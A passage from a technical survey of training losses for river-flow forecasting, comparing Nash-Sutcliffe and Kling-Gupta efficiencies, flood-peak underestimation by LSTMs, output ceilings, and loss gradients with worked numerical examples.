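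$$T=0.99\times(1,3)+0.01\times(2,22)\approx(1.0,\ 3.2)$$

| Forecast | NSE if quiet | NSE if flood | Average NSE | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (1.5, 12.5) | −44.3 | 0.55 | −21.9 | 45 |
| Nash-Sutcliffe (1.0, 3.2) | 0.98 | −0.77 | 0.10 | 89 |

The forecast with the best average NSE has almost twice the expected MSE of the forecast that minimises MSE, and it predicts a flow of 3.2 on the second day although the river has an even chance of reaching 22. NSE divides squared error by the variance of the observed flow, and a flood raises that variance, so the same error counts for less during a flood. The loss therefore penalises a false alarm in a quiet period far more than a missed flood.

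Adding a constant to the spread moves the best forecast part of the way back towards the mean. With 100 added to both spreads, it becomes (1.25, 7.8). Tyralis and Papacharalampous suggest adding a constant when the spread can be very small.

### When the effect disappears

The example is extreme because the record is only two days long. Over ten years, a river will have several floods, so every plausible record has about the same variance. The weights are then nearly equal, and the weighted mean approaches the ordinary one at a rate that depends on the skew. Tyralis and Papacharalampous simulated 10,000 series of 100 values each. When the values followed a normal distribution, forecasts from the two means had practically the same losses. When the values were lognormal, and therefore skewed, and also depended on one another, the ordinary mean had an average NSE of −0.23 and the weighted mean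 0.04.

A long record doesn't help if the variance itself stays uncertain. If a whole period will be either calm and dry or stormy and wet, adding more days doesn't make the two possibilities any more alike, and the loss still favours the calm one.

The effect also disappears if the divisor is fixed in advance. NSE* uses one $\sigma_b$ per basin, calculated once from the training record, so the divisor is the same whether or not the river floods. The best forecast is then again the conditional mean, which would be (1.5, 12.5) in the two-day example. Recalculating the variance for each short window of training data would bring the effect back, because the windows that contain floods would get the smallest weights.

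Even with fixed divisors, the weights matter when a model can't fit each river separately. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show this with twenty years of daily flow from ten French rivers. They first looked for a single hydrograph to forecast all ten. The Nash-Sutcliffe loss gave the least variable river 54% of the weight and each of the others less than 10%. The resulting hydrograph averaged 0.81 mm per day, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary mean, and was lower on 98% of days.

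They then fitted a small forecasting model to the same rivers, with five parameters shared between them, using the season and the flow on the previous two days. Fitting it with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss instead of squared error lowered the Nash-Sutcliffe loss on later data by 8% and raised the squared error by only 0.1%. This model's inputs include each river's recent flow, so it needs much less of a compromise between rivers than the first model did. This agrees with the US results, where the choice of loss mattered least for networks that received basin attributes.

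### Flattened floods

A network that predicts the conditional mean should flatten the hydrograph, because MSE is lowest when alpha equals *r*. If the total volume is right, alpha equals *r* exactly when it equals the square root of NSE, so comparing alpha with that square root is an easy way to check the prediction. Kratzert and colleagues (2019) report medians over 447 basins for their networks and for conceptual and physics-based models that other groups had calibrated for each basin. The high-flow bias is the error in the volume of the highest 2% of flows.

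| Model | Median NSE | Square root of NSE | Median alpha | Median high-flow bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, single network | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −14.8% |
| LSTM, average of eight | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.84 | −15.7% |
| HBV, average of 100 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.79 | −18.5% |
| SAC-SMA | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.78 | −20.4% |
| VIC | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −28.1% |

The medians agree closely with the formula, though they don't have to match it exactly. All of these models underestimate floods, and the LSTM does so least because it predicts river flow best. Its predicted high flows were still about 15% too low on a typical basin, even though it was among the most accurate models of its time.

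Averaging explains why the two averaged models have an alpha clearly below the square root of their NSE. Suppose each of eight networks has alpha equal to its *r*. Averaging their forecasts leaves the covariance with observed flow unchanged but lowers the variance, because the networks' disagreements partly cancel. Alpha therefore drops below *r*. From the published medians, *r* for the averaged LSTM is about 0.87, so increasing its departures from the mean by about 4% would both raise its forecast floods and lower its MSE.

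Averaging eight networks improved the NSE but made the high-flow bias slightly worse. It also moved a measure of bias in the driest 30% of days much further from its ideal of zero, from 26.5 to 55.1. A regulator who protects low flows might therefore prefer a single network, despite its lower NSE.

### One basin or many

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, surveyed 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that used LSTMs for rivers and found that 122 trained them on a single basin. The team trained one set of LSTMs on 531 US basins together and another on each basin separately, using the Nash-Sutcliffe loss for both, and averaged ten networks in each case.

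Regional training raised NSE, KGE, *r* and alpha. It improved the peak-timing error and the missed-peak rate only slightly, and it hardly changed the volume bias. Regional networks therefore match the observed flow more closely and produce higher flood peaks, but the peaks arrive at about the same time as before. The missed-peak rate ignores the height of the simulated peak, so it doesn't reflect the main improvement.

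The regional LSTM did worse than a smaller-scale model in some basins, and the researchers found no reliable way to tell in advance which ones. They could not identify the better model for the test period from scores in the training and validation periods.

Timing also depends on the kind of flood. *The ability of LSTM to model snowmelt versus rainfall generated floods*, a 2026 preprint, compares an LSTM with the regional flood service's HBV model in 103 catchments. The LSTM averaged an NSE of 0.85 and a KGE of 0.87. Both models put the peak on the right day more often for rain floods than for snowmelt floods, by 24 percentage points. One likely reason is that a snowmelt flood can last for weeks, with several days almost equally high, so a small error in flow can move the peak by days.

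The LSTM timed rain floods better than HBV in 83% of the catchments and snowmelt floods better in 64%. It predicted peak height better than HBV in more catchments for snowmelt floods than for rain floods, but the largest improvements were for rain floods, mainly where HBV had been wrong by more than 40%. A single NSE for each catchment can't show these differences. A service concerned with cloudbursts or the spring melt should look at the scores for that kind of flood.

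### A ceiling on extreme floods

An LSTM of the usual design can't predict a flow above a certain height, whatever the rain. Its last step is a weighted sum of the numbers $h_i$ that the network passes on from its memory, and each of these lies between −1 and 1:

$$\hat{y}=b+\sum_i W_i h_i\ \le\ b+\sum_i |W_i|$$

With $b=2$ and weights of 5, −3 and 4, the prediction can never exceed 14. Training sets the weights, so the ceiling depends on the floods in the training data. (If the modeller has rescaled the flows for training, the ceiling needs converting back.)

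Kratzert and colleagues calculated this ceiling for all their networks. In the ten-year test period, 10 observed flows across the 531 basins were above the regional network's ceiling. More than 6,000 were above the ceilings of the single-basin networks, which is over one day per basin per year. An LSTM trained on only one river would therefore often be unable to predict the year's biggest flood. Part of the difference may come from network size, since the single-basin networks had only 8 to 32 memory cells and the regional one had 256.

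Regional training doesn't always remove the problem. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments with the NSE* loss. The models could not predict more than 73 mm per day, although the training data contained a flood of 183 mm per day. For a basin of 100 square kilometres, these figures equal about 84 and 212 cubic metres per second.

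The loss penalized the network only slightly for underpredicting a flood in its training data. If flow in that basin has a standard deviation of 5 mm per day, a shortfall of 110 mm on one day adds about 465 to the sum of scaled squared errors. If the average NSE over the ten training years is 0.84, the other 700,000 or so days add about 110,000, so the worst flood in the data accounts for roughly 0.4% of the loss. Martel, Arsenault and colleagues, in *Exploring the ability of LSTM-based hydrological models to simulate streamflow time series*, describe the same difficulty for annual maximum flows, which are rare by definition and so make up little of any training set.

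Baste and colleagues then tested how the LSTM responds to storms beyond its training data. For 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments, they replaced the rain with amounts that Swiss meteorologists expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. As the storms grew, the LSTM turned a shrinking share of the rain into river flow. Hydrologists would expect the share to rise or stay level, because saturated soil can't absorb more water. Saturated memory cells explained only part of this, especially for one-day storms, when the LSTM's gates kept much of the extra rain out of its memory. A larger network and additional US training data helped, but didn't reliably fix the problem.

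The comparison model was a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 versions of HBV every day and HBV calculates how the water moves. The hybrid's response did not flatten in this way, but its median NSE on ordinary test data was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the LSTM alone. A modeller choosing by NSE would therefore pick the LSTM, even though its flattened response is a good reason not to use it for designing a dam spillway.

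The experiment shows that the LSTM's response is implausible, but it can't show that the hybrid's answers are right, because nobody has measured the flow from these imaginary storms. The researchers also changed only the rain, not the temperature or sunshine, and applied rainfall amounts for single weather stations to whole catchments, which probably exaggerates the storms.

Results from tests on real floods are milder. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, 2025) found hybrids and LSTMs about equally accurate in most cases, but in the most extreme ones the hybrids had slightly lower errors and predicted higher peaks. In an earlier test that Baste and colleagues review, researchers removed the largest floods from the training data. On the most extreme events, the LSTM beat one of two conceptual models and did slightly worse than the other.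 Such tests are harder than forecasting in practice, since a flood agency would include its record floods in the training data.

### Newer systems and changing ranks

The newest operational networks no longer flatten floods as much. RiverFormer, the transformer that Ozer and colleagues built, predicts a probability distribution for each day's flow. Its training maximises the probability that the distribution gives to the observed flow, instead of minimising squared error. The researchers retrained an LSTM on the same data with the same loss, and compared both with forecasts that Google had published from its own global LSTM. These are medians over 1,033 gauges for a single year, October 2020 to October 2021:

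| Model | r | alpha | beta | KGE | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverFormer | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Retrained LSTM | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Google's LSTM | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

RiverFormer and the retrained LSTM use the same loss, so the loss can't explain why one has an alpha of 0.93 and the other 0.83. RiverFormer's alpha is also above its *r*, the reverse of the older pattern. The slope of observed on simulated flow, *r* divided by alpha, is about 0.91, so RiverFormer's highest forecasts are probably a little too high on average, though one year of data is weak evidence.

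The medians of beta are almost perfect, but the volumes could still be wrong on many rivers. With an *r* of 0.85, an alpha of 0.93 and no volume error, NSE would be 0.72, whereas the median NSE is 0.59. Medians can't be combined exactly, but a gap this large suggests that RiverFormer simulates far too much water at some gauges and far too little at others.

Models often rank differently under different scores. In an early example, *Forecasting river discharge using machine learning methods* (van den Munckhof, 2020) compared an LSTM with a system of decision trees for simulating daily maximum flow on the Geul, a small river on the border of Belgium and the Netherlands. The trees had a slightly higher NSE, but the LSTM had a lower MAE. This would be expected if the trees made fewer very large errors and the LSTM was closer on ordinary days. Most of the models timed the peaks accurately but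 often underestimated their size.

In several of Ozer and colleagues' results by continent, the model with the higher KGE (the 2012 version) has the lower NSE. In the table, GloFAS is the physics-based global system and RiverMamba is the network that gives extremes extra weight.

| Region and period | Model | KGE | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania, 61 gauges, one year | RiverFormer | 0.52 | 0.35 |
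| | Retrained LSTM | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Africa, 102 gauges, one year | RiverMamba | 0.28 | −0.56 |
| | GloFAS | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| South America, 9 gauges, to May 2023 | GloFAS | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| | RiverFormer | 0.58 | 0.47 |

In South America, GloFAS had the highest KGE of the four models tested and the lowest NSE. Nine gauges are too few to conclude much about the continent, but the two scores can differ this way because, on a steady river, a volume error that lowers KGE modestly can push NSE below zero. A water manager who needs accurate volumes would want to see beta for each of those rivers before choosing either system.

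GloFAS led the comparison on 20-year floods even though its median NSE of 0.16 over all 1,033 gauges was the lowest. Flood rankings also depend on what counts as a detected flood. Ozer and colleagues set the threshold for each flood size from the observed record and required the forecast to exceed it. Google's researchers had earlier fitted a separate threshold to each model's simulated flows.

The choice of threshold matters for any model that underestimates flood peaks. Suppose a model simulates exactly 70% of the true flow every day, and the river floods at 100 cubic metres per second. If the observed threshold of 100 is applied to the simulated flow, the model misses every flood between 100 and 143. With a threshold of 70, it detects every flood with no false alarms. An agency that knows about this bias could issue good warnings by acting at a simulated flow of 70, but not by comparing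 the forecast directly with the height of the riverbank.

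## Training on the Kling-Gupta efficiency

An agency that knows its model underestimates flood peaks can lower its warning threshold to compensate. Modellers can also try to prevent the underestimation during training by replacing squared error with the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which directly rewards matching the variability and volume of the observed flow. *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric* (2026) argues for this change because squared error distorts flood peaks and the recessions after them, when accuracy is especially important.

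### Two calibrations of 49 Austrian rivers

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in their 2009 paper on 49 Austrian basins of 113 to 689 square kilometres, none dominated by snowmelt. They fitted a variant of HBV with six calibrated parameters to each basin twice, once to maximise NSE and once to maximise KGE. They calibrated on five years of daily flow and tested on the next three.

| Calibration period | Calibrated on NSE | Calibrated on KGE |
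|---|---|---|
| Basins with alpha within 10% of 1 | 18% | 100% |
| Basins with beta within 10% of 1 | 84% | 100% |

The correlations were almost the same under both calibrations, and NSE was only slightly lower under KGE. On the Pitten, the Zaya and the Glan, the switch to KGE lowered NSE although *r*, alpha and beta all moved closer to 1. The table sets the three rivers side by side and adds the square of *r*:

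| River | Calibrated on | r | alpha | beta | NSE | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaya | NSE | 0.714 | 0.871 | 1.019 | 0.484 | 0.510 |
| | KGE | 0.733 | 1.026 | 1.001 | 0.452 | 0.537 |
| Pitten | NSE | 0.863 | 0.899 | 1.028 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| | KGE | 0.866 | 1.004 | 1.016 | 0.730 | 0.750 |
| Glan | NSE | 0.888 | 0.912 | 1.028 | 0.786 | 0.789 |
| | KGE | 0.889 | 1.002 | 1.007 | 0.776 | 0.790 |

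The last column gives the highest NSE that each simulation's correlation allows. It is higher for the KGE calibration on all three rivers, though only negligibly on the Glan. The KGE calibrations therefore had timing and shape that were at least as good, and they scored a lower NSE only because their simulated flow varies as much as the river's does.

The benefit for variability carried over to the test years. The median alpha stayed close to 1 for the KGE calibrations, although the values scattered more widely around it, and flows simulated with the NSE calibrations still varied too little. The benefit for volume mostly disappeared, as volume errors grew under both calibrations and were only slightly worse under NSE. About 5% less rain and snow fell in the test years, which may partly explain the larger volume errors.

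Small parameter changes were enough to improve alpha and beta. In 14 of the 49 basins, no parameter moved by more than 10% of its allowed range. Typically, the KGE calibration made the surface store drain a little faster, which raises peaks and shortens recessions, and let less water percolate to the slow store. Gupta and colleagues warn that small errors in parameters transferred to an ungauged basin could worsen alpha or beta just as easily.

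In a later, larger study of floods, *On the choice of calibration metrics for "high-flow" estimation using hydrologic models*, Mizukami, Rakovec and colleagues (2019) calibrated two models on 492 US basins, using NSE, KGE and the bias in annual peak flow as targets. Calibrating on peak bias gave the best annual peaks but did poorly on other measures of high flow. Calibrating on NSE gave annual peaks more than 20% worse, mainly because the simulated flow varied too little. KGE gave better peaks than NSE and only slightly worse results on the other measures, particularly when the team changed the weights of its components.

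Both experiments support training on KGE rather than NSE for someone who wants simulated floods of realistic size. They don't show that training on KGE makes the model better at predicting which days will bring a flood, since the correlations in Austria hardly changed.

### What KGE training does to a linear model

Tyralis and Papacharalampous proved in 2026 that, in a linear model, the correlation doesn't change at all. A linear model forecasts flow as a weighted sum of its inputs, such as the flow on the last two days, plus a constant. The weights are called slopes. The result follows from looking at the components of KGE one at a time:

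1. The constant affects only beta, so the model can always set beta to 1.
2. Multiplying all the slopes by the same positive number changes alpha but not *r*.
3. The highest possible *r* therefore depends only on the proportions between the slopes, and least squares (the fit with the lowest MSE) already finds the best proportions.
4. The model can now scale the slopes until alpha is 1, without losing any correlation.

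Each component reaches its best possible value without harming the others, so no other choice of slopes has a higher KGE (as long as *r* is above zero). With $a_{\text{LS}}$ for the least-squares slopes and $\sigma_{\text{LS}}$ for the standard deviation of the least-squares forecast, the KGE slopes are

$$a_{\text{KG}}=\frac{\sigma_o}{\sigma_{\text{LS}}}\,a_{\text{LS}}=\frac{a_{\text{LS}}}{r}$$

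A least-squares forecast has alpha equal to *r* on its training data, so training on KGE amounts to least squares followed by stretching the forecast around its mean by a factor of 1/*r*.

Suppose a river has a mean flow of 30 cubic metres per second and a standard deviation of 20, and a least-squares forecast has an *r* of 0.8. On a day when the least-squares model forecasts 62, which is 32 above the mean, the KGE-trained model forecasts 70, which is 40 above it. If the relation is truly linear, the river averages about 62 on such days. The KGE-trained model therefore forecasts taller floods, but its highest forecasts are too high on average, as on the Pitten.

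The scores follow from *r* alone:

| | Least squares | Trained on KGE |
|---|---|---|
| alpha | $r$ | 1 |
| MSE ÷ variance of the river | $1-r^2$ | $2(1-r)$ |
| NSE | $r^2$ | $2r-1$ |
| KGE | $1-\sqrt{2}\,(1-r)$ | $r$ |

At *r* = 0.8, least squares has an NSE of 0.64 and a KGE of 1 − 1.414 × 0.2, or 0.72. Training on KGE gives 0.60 and 0.80. The cost in NSE grows quickly as the river gets harder to predict:

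| r | NSE, least squares | NSE, trained on KGE | KGE, least squares | KGE, trained on KGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

These formulas also fit some results from conceptual models, which are not linear. In *Reclaiming First Principles*, Vrugt, Frame and Bollman (2026) calibrated the Xinanjiang model to one year of hourly flow in the upper Severn in Wales. The NSE and KGE calibrations gave very similar hydrographs, with an NSE of 0.914 and a KGE of 0.955. If *r* is about 0.955, the formulas predict that switching from one score to the other will change NSE by only 0.002, so the choice hardly matters on a river this predictable. The Austrian experiment also fits, since NSE was close to 2 × KGE − 1 in the basins calibrated on KGE.

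Tyralis and Papacharalampous also fitted linear models to ten French rivers, with ten years for training and ten for testing. In every catchment, the model trained on KGE had a higher KGE over the training years, and the model fitted by least squares had a higher NSE. The pattern was nearly the same in the test years.

One of these models has only yesterday's flow as its input, and its KGE slope is the standard deviation of today's flow divided by that of yesterday's. Over ten years the two standard deviations are practically the same, as are the two means, so the slope is about 1 and the constant about 0. The KGE-trained model therefore forecasts that today's flow will equal yesterday's. This is the persistence forecast, which shows every flood a day late. Least squares moves this forecast slightly towards the mean, which lowers the squared error, but the forecast floods are still a day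 late.

### When the inputs say little about the flow

The 1/*r* stretch grows as the inputs become less informative. In a simulation by Tyralis and Papacharalampous with a million training cases, a rise of 1 in the input raised the average outcome by 0.6, and the correlation was only 0.29. Least squares recovered the slope of 0.6. KGE training gave a slope of about 2.1, so its forecast changed 3.5 times as much with the input as the average outcome did. Calculated from the formulas, its NSE is −0.43, compared with 0.08 for least squares.

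When the inputs have no correlation with river flow, a model trained with least squares forecasts the mean every day. Training on KGE can't produce this constant forecast, because its correlation with the observed flow is undefined. It produces fluctuations as large as the river's own, and with a single input, positive and negative slopes score equally well. The resulting forecast has an NSE of −1 but a KGE of 0, so KGE ranks these meaningless fluctuations above the constant forecast, which scores −0.41 if its correlation is set to zero.

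Correlations in real data are never exactly zero, but a correlation near zero is just as bad in practice. If the only input is a column of random numbers, its chance correlation with the flow over ten years of independent daily values will typically be about 0.017. Least squares gives the input a slope close to zero, which does little harm. KGE training makes that slope about 60 times larger, and its sign is as likely to be wrong as right on new data.

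Forecasts at long lead times come closest to this case. If *r* falls to 0.4 ten days ahead, a least-squares forecast varies only 40% as much as the river and has an NSE of 0.16. A KGE-trained forecast still shows floods of full size, but its NSE is −0.20, worse than forecasting the mean. A reader could not tell from its hydrograph that the forecast had become less reliable, whereas the flatter least-squares hydrograph at least gives some sign of the uncertainty.

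### Whether extra variance is extra information

In a linear model, the KGE-trained and least-squares forecasts can each be computed from the other. On the river with a mean of 30 and an *r* of 0.8, the KGE-trained forecast exceeds 70 on exactly the days when the least-squares forecast exceeds 62. A flood service that chooses its own warning threshold can therefore issue the same warnings from either forecast.

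The stretch does matter to someone who compares the forecast with the height of the riverbank. Suppose the river overflows at 70, two standard deviations above its mean, and that flow and forecast follow a joint normal distribution. Real flow is more skewed, but this assumption simplifies the arithmetic. The river then overflows on about 23 days in 1,000.

| Forecast | Days forecast above 70 | Correct | False alarms | Floods missed |
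|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 6 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| Trained on KGE | 23 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

The KGE-trained forecast catches 10 floods, more than twice as many as the least-squares forecast, but gives 13 false alarms, about six times as many. Lowering the threshold for the least-squares forecast to 62 would give the same counts.

The KGE-trained forecast also has the right number of flood days, 23, though fewer than half fall on the correct dates. The right count is useful for estimating how often a river will flood over the next 30 years, where the dates don't matter. But matching the mean and standard deviation doesn't guarantee the right number of extreme days on a river with skewed flows. Mizukami and colleagues found that adding randomly generated residuals to their simulations could also improve the high-flow measures, whichever score they had calibrated on, even though these residuals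 contain no information about any particular day.

A neural network is not a linear model, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous leave the extension to nonlinear models open. They also leave open which property of a day's possible outcomes a KGE-trained model forecasts. An idealised case gives a strong hint. Take one river with a very long record and a network flexible enough to learn anything from its inputs. No forecast has a higher correlation with the flow than the conditional mean. Stretching the conditional mean around the river's average leaves that correlation unchanged, so the highest KGE belongs to

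$$s_t=\bar{o}+\frac{m_t-\bar{o}}{r}$$

where $m_t$ is the conditional mean for day $t$ and $r$ is its correlation with the flow. The linear result has the same form.

This forecast depends on how predictable the river usually is, as well as on the day's possible flows. Suppose two rivers both average 20 cubic metres per second, and tomorrow's possible flows are identical on both, with a mean of 100. If the first river is usually predictable (*r* = 0.9) and the second is not (*r* = 0.6), the best forecasts under KGE are 109 for the first and 153 for the second. The forecast of 153 has no simple interpretation, whereas 100 is the average of tomorrow's possible flows.

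The formula also gives impossible negative flows in dry weather. On the second river, it would forecast −10 for a day with a conditional mean of 2. A conceptual model can't produce this, because its stores can't release a negative amount of water, and a modeller can force a network's output to stay positive. Either way, the extra variability has to come from high flows, or the KGE will be lower. A regulator who protects low flows should check how the change of score affected forecasts for the driest days.

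Training on KGE may also do more than stretch the forecasts if the model has rigid rules or if one network serves many rivers. The new target can then change which compromises the model makes, and so change *r*, as it did on the Zaya, where *r* rose from 0.714 to 0.733. Correlation is therefore the figure to compare after a switch to KGE. If it has not improved, the larger floods the model predicts come from the stretch.

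### Small batches

Neural networks usually learn from one small batch of days at a time. The training software calculates the loss on the batch, adjusts the network's weights slightly and moves on to the next. This works for squared error because the loss is an average over days, so the average over a random batch is a fair estimate of the average over the whole record. KGE depends on means, standard deviations and a correlation rather than an average over days, and these statistics differ between a small batch and the whole record.

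In the ten-day example from the section on comparing scores, flow ranges from 8 to 12 in the dry spell and from 80 to 120 in the wet spell. A model that forecasts 10 on every dry day and 100 on every wet day has *r* and alpha of 0.976, beta of 1 and KGE of 0.97 over all ten days. If each spell is its own batch, the forecast is constant within both, and KGE is undefined (or −0.41 by the usual convention). Training on such batches would push the model to add fluctuations within each spell, even if its inputs contain no information about them. This is the same 1/*r* stretch described earlier, but larger because *r* is much lower within a short spell.

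Very small batches make the correlation meaningless. In a batch of two days, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1 unless the flow doesn't change, because a straight line passes through any two points.

Mixing rivers in a batch inflates KGE, just as pooling them inflates NSE. If the ten flows came from a brook and a larger river, a network that predicted only the average flow of each would have a KGE of 0.97.

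One way round the problem is to avoid batches. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) trains small, interpretable rainfall-runoff models to maximise KGE over the whole training set. It repeats the training from ten random starting points and keeps the model with the highest KGE on a separate selection set. An algorithm splits the data so that the training, selection and test sets contain similar ranges of flow. This split favours a KGE-trained model, because how far it learned to stretch its forecasts in training will also suit the test data. In real forecasting, future flows may be more or less variable than past ones.

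*Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) also trains on KGE, in conceptual models with machine-learned parts for basins across the contiguous United States. It notes that training on KGE or on a version that puts the mean-flow benchmark at zero makes essentially no difference, because the second is a simple rescaling of the first. It reports alpha as $1-|1-\alpha|$, so 0.8 and 1.2 both become 0.8. This makes models easier to rank but hides whether a model's flow varies too little or too much, which a flood service would want to know after KGE training. Neither work tests a KGE loss in an LSTM trained on hundreds of basins.

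Another way round comes from a remark that Gupta and colleagues made before they introduced KGE. They pointed out that one can cure the flattening by stretching the observations instead:

$$o^*_t=\bar{o}+\frac{o_t-\bar{o}}{r}$$

A simulation that minimises squared error against the stretched observations $o^*_t$ has an alpha of 1 against the real flow. In a linear model, minimising this error gives exactly the same slopes as training on KGE. The error is still an average over days, so it should work with batches of any size, and each basin can have its own fixed stretch. The modeller needs the correlation *r* in advance, for example from a first round of ordinary training. A simpler alternative is to train on squared error as usual and stretch the finished forecasts. Both methods can produce negative flows, and neither adds information to the forecasts.

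### The gradient, day by day

Training also needs the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each forecast. The recipe by Vrugt and colleagues begins with the means, the standard deviations, *r*, alpha and beta over the $n$ days, and the loss $L=1-\text{KGE}$. For each day it then calculates how the three components respond to a change in that day's simulated flow:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_t}=\frac{o_t-\bar{o}}{(n-1)\,\sigma_s\sigma_o}-r\,\frac{s_t-\bar{s}}{(n-1)\,\sigma_s^2}$$

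$$\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial s_t}=\frac{s_t-\bar{s}}{(n-1)\,\sigma_s\sigma_o},\qquad \frac{\partial \beta}{\partial s_t}=\frac{1}{n\,\bar{o}}$$

(The standard deviations in these formulas divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$.) The gradient for that day combines them:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t}=\frac{1}{L}\left[(r-1)\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_t}+(\alpha-1)\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial s_t}+(\beta-1)\frac{\partial \beta}{\partial s_t}\right]$$

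The last step multiplies each day's value by the sensitivity of that day's flow to each model parameter and sums the results over all days. These formulas are safer to copy than the paper's boxed algorithm, which inverts the ratios alpha and beta. With alpha inverted, a simulation that varies too little would appear to vary too much, and training would flatten it further.

Here is the gradient for the damped simulation of the five-day flood, expressed as the change in each score for one extra cubic metre per second on a given day:

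| Day | Observed | Simulated | Change in KGE | Change in NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | −0.006 | −0.003 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | −0.001 | −0.003 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | +0.014 | +0.018 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | +0.004 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | −0.006 | −0.003 |

Both scores would improve if the model simulated a higher flood on day 3 and lower flows on days 1, 2 and 5. On day 4, when the simulated flow is already 5 too high, lowering it would improve NSE but raising it further would improve KGE. This is because raising a flow that is above the simulated mean adds to both the spread and the volume, and this simulation has too little of each. Moving a forecast towards that day's observation always reduces squared error, but moving it away can improve KGE by bringing the spread and volume of the whole record closer to those observed.

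Two of the gradient formulas divide by $\sigma_s$, the standard deviation of the simulated flow, which is zero when the output is constant. A network often starts training with nearly constant output. If its flow varies 1% as much as the river's, the gradient for *r* is 100 times as large as it would be for the same pattern with the river's full variability, so the first steps of training could be erratic. Adding a small constant to $\sigma_s$ in the denominators keeps the values finite, much as Kratzert and colleagues did with the divisor of their Nash-Sutcliffe loss. KGE is undefined for a batch in which the river is dry throughout, because it divides by $\bar{o}$ and $\sigma_o$, which are both zero.

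The gradient also divides by $L$, which is zero for a perfect simulation. Tyralis and Papacharalampous avoid this division by using the squared loss, $(1-\text{KGE})^2$, which is minimized by the same forecast and needs no square root.

They also found a case in which no best forecast exists. A linear model with one input and a fixed constant can't adjust its mean freely, and its loss may keep falling as the slope approaches zero, where the loss is undefined. Training would then move towards a flat line without reaching it. Most networks can shift their average output, so this should be rare in practice.

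The small size of the gradient is a lesser problem. Vrugt and colleagues report that NSE and KGE have gradients orders of magnitude smaller than those of summed squared or absolute errors. The NSE loss is the summed squared error divided by a constant, so a larger step size compensates. For KGE, a suitable step size or an optimiser that adapts its own should also help. In their test on the Severn, plain gradient descent from 20 random starting points reduced the KGE loss quickly and reached similar final values in most runs.

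Neural-network software can calculate all of these derivatives automatically. Vrugt and colleagues compared automatic gradients with their exact formulas on four conceptual models, and the two agreed closely for KGE. A modeller who trains an LSTM on KGE therefore doesn't have to program the derivatives, but does have to decide which days and rivers go into each calculation of *r*, alpha and beta.

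## Losses for peaks and timing, and forecasts that give a distribution

Training on the Kling-Gupta efficiency can make simulated flood peaks higher, but it does little to improve their timing. Training directly on the peak-timing error doesn't work, because finding a peak is a discrete step that provides no gradient.

In the example of the flood that is perfect except for coming one day late, the simulated flows are 10, 10, 20, 80, 30 and the gauge recorded 10, 20, 80, 30, 10. Raising the simulated flow on day 3 from 20 to 21 brings it closer to the recorded 80, but the highest simulated flow is still on day 4. The timing error stays at one day until the simulated flow on day 3 exceeds that on day 4, then drops to zero. The gradient method of Vrugt and colleagues requires the change in the loss for a small change in each day's simulated flow. With peak-timing error as the loss, that change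 is zero on every day, so training leaves the parameters as they are. Missed-peak rates and F1 scores have the same problem, so modellers train on smoother substitutes.

### Giving floods more weight

The simplest substitute multiplies each squared error by a weight that grows with the observed flow:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}w(o_t)\,(s_t-o_t)^2$$

The forecast with the lowest expected loss is $\mathbb{E}[w(Y)Y]/\mathbb{E}[w(Y)]$. The target of the Nash-Sutcliffe loss has the same form, but here the weights are larger for floods than for quiet periods. Copying flood days into the training data has the same effect as weighting them.

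The storm example from the section on squared error shows how large the shift is. Tomorrow's flow has a 70% chance of being 20 cubic metres per second and a 30% chance of being 120, and the river overflows at 60. The table includes two transformed losses discussed below.

| Training loss | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 50 |
| Squared error weighted by observed flow | 92 |
| Squared error, with ten extra copies of each flood day | 102.5 |
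| Squared error of the square roots | 41 |
| Squared error of the logarithms | 34 |

Both weighted forecasts are far above the banks, even though the storm has a 70% chance of missing. Weighting changes nothing when the outcome is certain. It raises the forecast most when a flood is possible but doubtful, so it catches more floods but also gives more false alarms.

Martel and colleagues tried the copying method on 88 catchments in Quebec. They added ten more copies of each of the highest 1% of flows to the training data, which raised their share of the examples to about 10%. The resulting LSTM had a lower KGE than the same network trained without the copies, and its errors in annual maximum flow were similarly worse. The copies may not have helped because they added no new storms. The team left the method out of its final model.

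Extra weighting in the loss did not help, but feeding the network the output of HYDROTEL, a physics-based model, raised KGE sharply. The best version overall combined HYDROTEL's output with extra weather data and an attention mechanism.

RiverMamba, the network that gives extremes extra weight, did best on 5- and 10-year floods in the comparison by Ozer and colleagues, but its median NSE was 0.36 against RiverFormer's 0.59, and its KGE was 0.58 against 0.69. The two networks differ in much more than their losses, so the weighting can explain only part of this gap.

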